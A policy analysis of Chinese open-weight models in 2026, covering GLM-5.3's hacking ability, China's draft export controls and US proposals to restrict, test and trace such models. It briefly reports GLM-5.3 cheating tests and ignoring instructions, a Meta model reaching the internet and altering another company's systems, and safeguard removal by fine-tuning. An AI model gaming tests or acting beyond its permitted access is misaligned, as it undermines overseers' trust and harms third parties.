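Z.ai defended that decision by comparing it with Anthropic's treatment of Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their best models for finding exploits. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may not be able to register, or may not want to send unpublished code to an American company.

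Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and the company accepts that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. But defenders also have to check what the models find. In the CyberGym experiment, there were 84 crashes for every confirmed new vulnerability. If checking a crash takes half an hour, a maintainer would spend 42 hours, about a working week, to confirm one vulnerability. Newer models may reduce this work, but an attacker needs only one working exploit and doesn't have to check everything.

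Z.ai also gave its partners only 14 days. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Z.ai's partners probably had enough time to test the safeguards, but not to repair much of the world's software.

Defenders have another reason to be careful with GLM-5.3: it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports instruction violations alongside the successful attacks. Z.ai evidently knew of the risk, since it limited the websites the model could reach during ExploitBench to prevent cheating. A company that lets such an agent search its network for weaknesses would need similar limits.

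### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed bringing exports of advanced AI models under its own licensing system. China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and a restricted one needs a licence. Companies can export anything else without a licence, but they have to register the contract. The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit 14 and restrict 26.

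The official announcement, by the Ministry of Commerce (商务部 (2026)) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, lists the AI categories as large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It does not mention weights, but it says the controls will not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

The technical limits are in an annex. 荣智慧 (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, explains that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

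- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first is the threshold that the Biden administration chose in January 2025. The parameter test catches models that the compute test would miss. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token, so to reach the compute threshold in pretraining Moonshot would have needed:

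*10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens*

That is 160 trillion tokens, nearly 11 times what Meta used for Llama 3. K3 exceeds the parameter limit regardless. GLM-5.3, the model that worried American evaluators most, has about a third of the parameters it would need to exceed that limit, but the controls might still cover it because of its ranking.

Rankings are an odd basis for a legal duty. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the draft names no specific rankings and that they could concern performance, use or efficiency. A small Qwen model could be one of the most used in the world even though it is far from the best. A model could also become free to export just because ten others had overtaken it. That may be intentional, since the ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue,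 in answers reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

The draft would also control models based on their training data, regardless of size. It would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for data most sensitive to national security, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", a broader category one level below.

### Hosted access, overseas servers and open release

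The commerce ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table applies the ministry spokesperson's answers, as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
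| Offers a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Published the weights before the rules | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Installs an unpublished model on its own cloud servers abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |

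According to the Reuters report, researchers at several Chinese laboratories were unsure about the last row and asked for guidance on training or running models on foreign companies' servers abroad.

Like the American rule of January 2025, the Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access. The American rule also exempted all published weights, but the Chinese draft exempts only past releases, and a company has to apply before publishing a new restricted model. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction between past and future releases.

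The ministry says that companies with automatic licences can export almost as soon as they report. If it keeps to that, the procedure will hardly slow companies down. But the procedure still gives officials notice of each release and a chance to object before anyone can download the weights.

### What already applies

The catalogue was still a draft at the end of October, and the ministries were accepting comments until 15 November. But a temporary registration rule took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. A company must register the recipient, destination, use and expected price before exporting a listed technology. The rule covers sales of technology, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and takeovers that give a foreign party control of the technology. It also covers deals already under way.

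An open-weight release appears to count. This isn't explicit in the announcement, but an open licence permits use abroad, and 玉渊谭天 (2026), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. It is unclear whom they listed as the recipient, since anyone can download an open model. The account has good reason to reassure foreign users, but its claim is specific enough that the two companies could contradict it.

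荣智慧 treats Kimi K3 as exempt because Moonshot had already published it, but hosting agreements are a harder case. K3's licence requires large cloud companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access, and that agreement looks much like a licence to use Chinese technology abroad. If the ministry treated it as one, Microsoft or Amazon might depend on a Chinese registration to host weights that everyone else can download freely.

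### Is Beijing closing the door?

The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and targets no particular country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who points out that the United States, the EU and Japan also control technology exports. There is some support for calling the revision routine. According to 商务部 (2025), the ministry had already revised the catalogue in 2008, 2020 and 2023 before the July 2025 changes, and 17 of the 40 new entries are unrelated to AI.

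The size of the revision is less ordinary. According to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025), the ministry added one technology, for making battery cathodes, and removed three in July 2025. The 2020 revision, with 23 additions, is closer in size, and it shows that Beijing can use a routine procedure as leverage. Two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing restricted exports of recommendation technology like TikTok's, which gave it a say in the sale.

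A more recent deal probably influenced the new draft. The Chinese founders of Manus, an AI agent, moved the company to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026. 荣智慧 argues that the affair helped advance the new controls, and the registration rule's clause on foreign takeovers covers this kind of case. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, thinks China prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. That preference explains why hosted access is free of controls, but it is hard to reconcile with automatic licences for giving the weights away.

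Others see the draft as an attempt to control hacking in particular. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) links these entries to Z.ai's model. The spokesperson said such technology could be used against critical infrastructure and endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China were also making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

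But GLM-5.3 can't have prompted the draft. 玉渊谭天 says that officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026, before Z.ai announced the model, and adjusted some of the AI limits as the industry developed. Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview could have influenced them from the beginning.

The entry on malicious code could matter more to open models than the size limits do, because a prohibited technology cannot get a licence, while a restricted model can get one automatically. GLM-5.3 finds vulnerabilities, which would make it restricted, but it also writes working exploits. If officials decided that a general-purpose model with this ability was a technology for generating malicious code, Z.ai could not publish the next version. Officials may well intend the entry to cover only specialised attack tools, but companies have good reason to want the clearer guidance that lawyers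 involved in the drafting say they are seeking.

### Openness and control in Chinese policy

There was speculation well before October that Beijing might stop the releases. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with closed ones so fast. Later that month, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", which some people took to mean that the releases would continue.

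In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the second of Xi's four views on AI called for awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and the 2023 rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both. Webster concluded in August that the government wanted both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them.

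The October draft lets releases continue but gives officials a way to stop them, as one would expect from a government in that position. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, similarly argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

This seems right, and more convincing than the claims that nothing has changed or that Chinese developers are about to stop releasing models openly. The draft offers open releases automatic licences, which officials would hardly have done if they wanted to end such releases. But it exempts only past releases, and officials who wanted only to protect unpublished technology could have exempted future ones too. How the ministry handles the next few licences will be better evidence of its aims than the draft's text. If one company gets approval in a day and another,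 with a model that is better at hacking, waits three months, the controls are aimed at hacking. If every leading model waits, Beijing has begun to end open releases.

### If the releases stopped

If Beijing stopped new releases, people who had already downloaded a model could go on running it, and permissive licences such as DeepSeek's MIT licence have no expiry date. Airbnb's Qwen assistant would keep answering guests, and the thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face would still work.

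The controls would stop the supply of better Chinese base models. If open models are now 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking and the closed ones keep improving at the same pace, a company that stayed with its current Chinese model would be 16 to 19 months behind a year later. It could instead switch to the best open model from another country, and its loss would then be the difference between that model and the Chinese one it would otherwise have had. In July 2026 that difference was substantial for the largest models, since Lambert rated the American model Inkling below K3. It is probably smaller for the small models that most people download, because Google and OpenAI publish some too. Small Qwen models might also stay outside the controls, unless the rankings count popularity.

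A model slowly goes out of date as new programming tools and events appear after its training, but this kind of ageing is cheap to repair. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens of recent text would take about 43,000 chip-hours at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3, or roughly $170,000 at $4 an hour. A mid-sized company could afford that, or several could share the cost.

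Builders could also keep improving a base model that nobody was updating. Cursor made Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights as Composer 2, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. Companies that mostly fine-tune for one industry would therefore notice a halt in new releases later than companies that compete on general ability. A halt would also be slow to affect attackers, who already have GLM-5.3 and can train it further.

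Thorbecke expects start-ups and research institutions abroad to suffer even more than the Chinese AI industry. This is plausible for research groups, because they need weights to study and few can pay for large-scale hosted access. Start-ups have more choice, but they would be in a weaker position to negotiate prices with OpenAI or Anthropic if their only alternative were an aging Chinese model rather than the next release.

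A sudden stop would hurt unprepared companies most. They can reduce that risk now by keeping their own copies of the weights they depend on and their fine-tuning data, and by occasionally testing whether the same fine-tuning works on a base model from another country. The data matters most because companies can use it to train a new adapter for another base model, where an adapter trained for Qwen would be useless.

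## November 2026: proposals to restrict, test and trace Chinese models and their derivatives

Some members of Congress wanted Americans to depend less on Chinese models, whether or not Beijing's draft controls eventually cut off the supply of new ones. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on their inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. Its 12 recommendations would widen some existing government bans and help buyers find out which models a product contains.

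### The chairmen's findings

During a seven-month inquiry, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained documents and briefings from the three companies, received classified briefings, and consulted American AI developers, security executives, agencies and academics. They also examined whether American businesses had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release.

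The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The companies' experience shows how Chinese models get into American products, but not how often. Some of the developers the committees consulted compete with Chinese developers. The table lists the five findings with some of the report's evidence, taken from the news site Bot Mutiny's summary, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

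| Finding | Evidence cited | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Americans use Chinese open models widely, and much of the use is hard to track | 41% of a year's downloads from the main repository | Downloads don't measure use |
| Price, customisation and performance drive adoption | The best American open model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones | Rankings change within months |
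| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models | The September advisory on distillation | How much the copied outputs helped |
| Open release is a deliberate state strategy to create dependence | State Council policy, state investors and subsidised computing | How far companies act on state policy and how far on their own interests |
| The risks are growing | Tests of insecure code and of Z.ai's hacking ability | How often the flaws cause harm in real products |

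In the third finding, the chairmen also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If that is right, some American firms are helping to build Chinese models through ordinary sales, which controls on distillation would not affect.

The chairmen also report that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. At $4 per chip-hour, that would pay for 64 chips for about 17 hours. A criminal group could easily afford this, which is strong evidence that refusal training can't protect the public once a model's weights are released.

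But restricting American customers wouldn't protect the public from that either. The committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on DeepSeek in American offices wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using it.

IANS reports that a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that China's army wanted models from four Chinese companies for another project, on a network with no internet connection. The committees point out that American companies use some of the same model families. The army's demand shows that it finds the models useful, but it isn't evidence about whether Airbnb's own copy of Qwen is safe.

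### The recommendations

The 12 recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them a national open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models.

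The chairmen also want to ban federal agencies and their contractors from doing government work with models developed in China unless they obtain a waiver, which would be hard to get. A second ban would stop operators of critical infrastructure from using such models for high-risk functions. Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests. The bans are milder than the report's language about addiction and dependence might suggest, and they depend heavily on which models count as Chinese.

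### How far the Huawei comparison goes

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, which led to the roughly $5 billion replacement programme. The chairmen also cite the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose products had become common in American police departments, farms and utilities by the time the US government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

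The comparison holds for how the technology spreads, because each buyer makes a sensible decision about price and nobody is responsible for the combined result. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always neglect security for a lower initial cost. The comparison also fits governments that buy Chinese models, chips and cloud services together, as Sharma argued.

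It fits a downloaded model much less well, because network equipment carries live traffic and needs updates from its maker, while a model can run without a connection to its developer. The committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Models are also harder to find than Huawei's radios, which an engineer can locate on a mast and the government can pay to replace. As the foreword rightly warns, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, so a government could never be sure it had found every copy. A known copy is usually easier to replace than a radio, though, and DoorDash could switch most of its uses almost immediately. A replacement programme for models would therefore probably cost less per system than the Huawei programme but be less complete. This makes the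 chairmen's case for keeping records stronger than their case for expecting another $5 billion bill.

### Procurement bans already in force

Congress has already restricted the military's use of Chinese AI through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High-Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law firm WilmerHale's guide, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), adds that the ban covers contractors and that the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. Section 6604 gives the Director of National Intelligence a similar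 instruction.

The law firm Freshfields compares the AI ban with section 889 of the 2019 defence act, the main ban on Huawei equipment in federal purchasing. Section 889 can disqualify a contractor that uses Huawei equipment anywhere in its business. The AI ban covers work on defence and intelligence contracts, so a contractor could keep a Chinese model in an unrelated part of its business. It would still have to investigate the origin and ownership of any AI it used on those contracts.

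In a separate ban, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to order civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order is dated 24 July, but the government published it only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from issuance to ask for an exception. The notice doesn't specify whether that period began on 24 July or on publication, so the deadline could be 22 September, four weeks before publication, or 19 December.

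The order applies to derivatives, since it covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it does not define "implementation". A product built on R1's weights surely counts, though one that was only trained on R1's answers might not.

The order's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service and phone app, which send data to servers in China. On the weights themselves, DHS writes only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Civilian agencies must also remove derivatives of R1 that they run on their own servers, even though most of the risks the order cites don't arise there.

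DHS could reply that a buyer doesn't need proof of a backdoor to choose another supplier, and that agencies with a strong need can apply for exceptions. This argument is convincing for purchases, where the government has plenty of alternatives. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

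The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all AI from foreign adversaries in federal systems. It was still a bill when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, welcomed the DHS order in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Several states have also acted, including Virginia, Texas and New York (Fedasiuk, *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, 2026).

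Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, suggests instead barring federal contractors from using any AI that processes data on servers located in, or accessible to, a foreign adversary. This rule would cover an American product that quietly sends requests to DeepSeek's API, but not a local copy of DeepSeek's weights. It would target the data risk specifically, without requiring anyone to trace which models a product was derived from.

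### Critical infrastructure

There is no general federal ban on Chinese models in power grids, water systems or hospitals. Creating one would take a new law or rules from the agencies that regulate each industry.

The chairmen want to exclude the models from "high-risk" functions, which is sensible because the risks vary so much among a utility's uses. A hijacked chatbot that explains water bills may give customers false answers or expose their personal data, while a hijacked agent that can open valves may cut off their water supply. The exclusion would need to cover derivatives to have much effect, since a utility is more likely to buy a finished product than to download Qwen.

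The main objection is that a model's nationality is a poor guide to its safety in these jobs. CAISI found DeepSeek's agents much easier to hijack than leading American ones, but an American model with weak safeguards would also be dangerous if it controlled a valve. Supporters can answer that hijacking tests don't find well-hidden backdoors, and that an operator has little reason to accept even a small risk if another supplier is available. Both points are good, and the best rule would probably require every model in these jobs to pass a hijacking test, and exclude Chinese models and their derivatives only where a failure could endanger lives.

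### Supply-chain rules under Executive Order 13873

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if it poses an unacceptable security risk. The order covers acquiring, installing and using the technology, so it might apply to free downloads as well as sales. Commerce has used this power against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and against Chinese software in internet-connected cars.

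The rule on cars shows how awkward derivatives would be. It exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes without sharing the result. If Commerce copied that exemption for AI, the public Qwen file might escape the rule while an insurer's private fine-tune of it would be covered. (Weights might not qualify for the exemption at all, because it requires complete, human-readable source code.)

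Fedasiuk would use the order mainly to set standards. BIS would treat model repositories as part of the technology supply chain and require them to document each model's origin and scan it for known signs of poisoning. Models on American cloud services would have to meet a minimum score on tests such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmark. Many Chinese models would have failed at the time of the proposal.

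Model repositories do have a security problem. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious, and the count covers uploaders of every nationality. Separately, Pillar Security found a way to hide instructions in a common type of model file, and Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue.

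Fedasiuk opposes an outright ban because dozens of other sites carry the same files and because a ban could cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. People can also avoid standards for American hosts by downloading from a repository abroad. But most businesses want a reputable host, so the standards could still affect much of the commercial market.

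### Sanctions and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the Treasury freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. SC Media notes that Michael Kratsios raised possible sanctions in the April memorandum on distillation. H.R. 8283, the bill on model extraction, would also provide for sanctions.

Congress added an exception to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs. Courts applied the exception to TikTok in 2020, but none has decided whether it covers model weights.

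Weights are published files made partly from text, which supports applying IEEPA's exception for informational materials, but people mostly use them to run a machine rather than to read. Executive Order 13873 also rests on IEEPA, so if the exception covers weights, it reduces Commerce's supply-chain power over imported models as well as the Treasury's power.

Sanctions could nevertheless work indirectly. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, Microsoft would probably need the government's permission to sign the hosting agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires, or to pay Moonshot a share of revenue. Sanctions would be much harder to apply to small hosts that need no agreement and companies that run K3 internally. Existing derivatives would keep working, and their makers often don't owe the Chinese developer any payment or agreement that sanctions could block.

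Congress can also avoid the exception by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024, because the exception limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. A similar law for models would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Liability for hosts

No federal law clearly makes a repository responsible for distributing a poisoned model, and Fedasiuk thinks Congress should begin extending software liability to cover this. The liability order that administration officials reportedly discussed would be stricter but cover only hosts of Chinese models.

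General host liability can reach derivatives without anyone defining a Chinese model, because the host answers for whatever it distributes. The disadvantage is cost. Even a modest $1,000 test of each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million or so repositories would cost:

*2,900,000 × $1,000 = $2.9 billion*

At least half the models have fewer than 200 downloads, so a host facing that bill would delete most of them instead. Researchers and hobbyists would lose far more than attackers, who could move their files elsewhere.

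Congress could reduce this problem by requiring cheap automated scans of everything and full tests only of models that a host sells as a service. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would give legal protection to people who meet set conditions. Congress could combine the two approaches by protecting hosts that scan files and remove those they know to be harmful.

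### Extending review before release to open models

The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing AI before release, which apparently leaves out open models, is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the White House has refused to hand it over in a freedom-of-information case.

Mark MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, considers the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses might face export controls as Anthropic did. He wants it to include open models and gives Meta as an example. During security tests, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new version from the same testing.

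One objection to the review is that users can remove the safeguards it approved. MacCarthy points out that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer who does this. A review could better answer the objection by requiring developers to test a version of each open model fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

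A second objection is that a rejected model would spread anyway. MacCarthy replies that bad actors might not get the weights easily, because they would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, and a US ban can reach both. Driving a dangerous model underground would also make it harder to find and unattractive to ordinary businesses. He compares this with laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people evade them. His reply is convincing for ordinary companies, but skilled attackers could still get the files from a site abroad. He accepts that reaching people abroad depends on cooperation with other governments, especially China's.

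Derivatives would need a separate rule. Volunteers would have to seek review for small fine-tunes if every upload counted as a release, but a review limited to base models would not have covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by further training an older base. A threshold based on compute would probably miss it too. Reviewers could instead ask for a new test when a derivative's developer reports a large gain in a dangerous ability, though this depends on honest reporting.

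### An AI bill of materials

The AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea through similar proposals for hardware.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have published minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), a record of an AI system's components. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that the guidance adds details of models, datasets, performance, infrastructure and security to ordinary software records. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* describes the guidance as voluntary. Agencies could make it binding on their suppliers by writing it into contracts.

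On paper, the record reaches derivatives better than any other tool, but it depends on every maker in the chain. At most 40% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. If each of three successive derivatives had a 40% chance of doing so, the chance of a complete record would be:

*0.4³ = 0.064, or about 6%*

A mandatory record could raise that figure a lot without banning anything. Cursor's customers would also have learned about Kimi from it before an outside developer told them. The obvious weakness is false entries. A confidential comparison of weights could catch many of them, but not undisclosed distillation.

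Fedasiuk proposes an additional label, on which the Federal Trade Commission would require AI services to disclose where they process and store data. Buyers need to know both a model's ancestry and its location, because they can't infer one from the other. Fedasiuk admits that labels help only buyers who care about them.

### The First Amendment question

Procurement bans raise few free-speech problems because a government may choose its software supplier, but requiring permission to publish weights raises serious ones. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway.

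The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect the film. Applied to models, these rules would give officials a short deadline and prevent them from blocking a release indefinitely by doing nothing.

American readers have First Amendment rights, even though a Chinese company publishing from Beijing does not. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. An American who downloads Qwen could rely on that case, and an American who publishes a derivative could also claim their own right to free speech.

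The government's best recent precedent is the TikTok case of January 2025. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law because TikTok collected data on millions of Americans. That reasoning would support limits on DeepSeek's hosted service. It is much less useful against weights that people run on their own machines, because those send no data to China. To restrict them, the government would have to cite the risk of hijacking, hidden flaws or misuse, and show that a narrower measure such as testing would not be enough.

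### What was law in early December 2026

| Measure | Status | Legal basis | Reach over derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for the Defense Department and work on its contracts | Law | Section 1532 | Depends on who developed the derivative |
| DeepSeek ban for civilian agencies | In force | 2018 supply-chain act | Products built on DeepSeek's models |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work | Proposed | New law | Depends on the definition |
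| Ban in high-risk infrastructure functions | Proposed | New law or industry rules | Depends on the definition |
| Supply-chain rules for models | Drafts reported, none issued | Executive Order 13873 | Could cover Chinese parts of American products |
| Sanctions for distillation | Proposed and threatened | IEEPA or a new law | Mainly hosts that need a licence |
| Liability for hosts | Proposed; an executive order only reported | New law or order | Every model a host distributes |
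| Review of open models before release | Proposed; the voluntary review covers closed models | New law for a mandatory review | Only if a derivative counts as a new release |
| AI bill of materials | Voluntary guidance; broader use proposed | None for a general duty | All declared ancestors |

The restrictions on private companies are therefore still only proposals or press reports. In July, Cooper (2026) relayed in Engadget a CNBC report that the government wanted to limit corporate use of Chinese AI, but no general limit has followed.

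Congress was also working on next year's defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had reported its version on 16 June and the House had passed a bill on 22 July, but neither had become law. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to protect access to open models, saying they lower costs across the economy.

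### What makes a model Chinese?

Several of these proposals depend on how a Chinese model is defined. The *any Chinese ancestor* definition would count a model as Chinese if it, or any model its weights descend from, came from a Chinese developer. The *share of compute* definition would count a model as Chinese if Chinese developers supplied more than half of its training operations. The *observed behaviour* definition would count a model as Chinese if it showed the political slant that reviewers have found in Chinese models, wherever its weights came from.

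| Model | Any Chinese ancestor | Share of compute | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Qwen model that an American insurer fine-tuned | Chinese | Chinese (over 99.99%) | Probably Chinese, unless training removed the slant |
| Composer 2 | Chinese | Not Chinese (about 25%) | Unknown without a test |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Chinese, because DeepSeek made it | Not Chinese (about 0.1%) | Chinese |
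| An American model trained partly on Qwen's outputs | Not Chinese | Not Chinese (about 0%) | Possibly Chinese |

The insurer's model is the easy case. If Alibaba trained the base on 18 trillion tokens and the insurer added 100 million, the insurer supplied about 0.0006% of the training compute. Even so, the model could pass the behaviour test. Perplexity's largely uncensored R1 1776 might also pass, though it would still count as Chinese under the other two tests.

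Composer 2 divides the tests because Cursor added three times as much compute as Moonshot had used. The result also depends on where the line is. If Chinese developers used an amount *C* and the law sets the maximum Chinese share at *s*, an American company reaches the limit by adding:

*C × (1 − s) ÷ s*

With a limit of 50%, a company must add at least *C* of its own training compute, and Cursor has added well over that. With a limit of 10%, it must add 9*C*, and neither Composer 2 nor Composer 2.5 qualifies as American. A company could also meet the requirement with training that used a lot of compute but changed the model little.

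The tests' results differ most for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took about a thousandth as much compute as Meta's original training, so the model counts as American under the compute test. Including the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train R1's own base would raise the Chinese share to about 34%, still below half. The model would also count as American under an ancestry test based only on where the weights originated, since they came from Meta. But CrowdStrike found that the model had R1's bias against politically sensitive customers, often in a stronger form.

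The last model has no Chinese weights. If a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters generated 10 billion tokens of its training data, doing so took about 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations, one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3. Yet R1-Distill-Llama-70B shows that training on one model's outputs can transfer a bias to another company's weights. Extending the ancestry test to outputs would cover this model, but it would also raise doubts about any model trained on web data, which contains a lot of AI-written text.

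Behaviour is closest to what a customer cares about, but it is an unstable basis for a legal category. Suppose the law classed a model as Chinese if it scored above 10% on CAISI's measure of party talking points. DeepSeek's V3.1, which scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, would count as Chinese only when tested in Chinese. The original R1 scored 0.9% and 9.3%, so it wouldn't count as Chinese in either language. A model with a hidden backdoor could also score below the threshold.

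The laws already in force mostly apply according to who developed the model instead. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in a database of AI laws, describes a definition that names DeepSeek and High-Flyer and extends to companies on certain lists or under foreign influence. This definition plainly covers R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but it is less clear whether it covers Composer 2, which an American company developed from a Chinese base. A defence contractor whose engineers use Cursor would want written guidance before relying on either answer.

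No single definition can serve all these purposes. Ancestry is the best guide to which known flaws to test for, and it may justify a ban where an undetected backdoor could kill people. For most other uses, buyers should decide whether to accept a model based on its test results. Compute share is the least useful of the three criteria, since it would clear R1-Distill-Llama-70B despite the bias that CrowdStrike measured in it.
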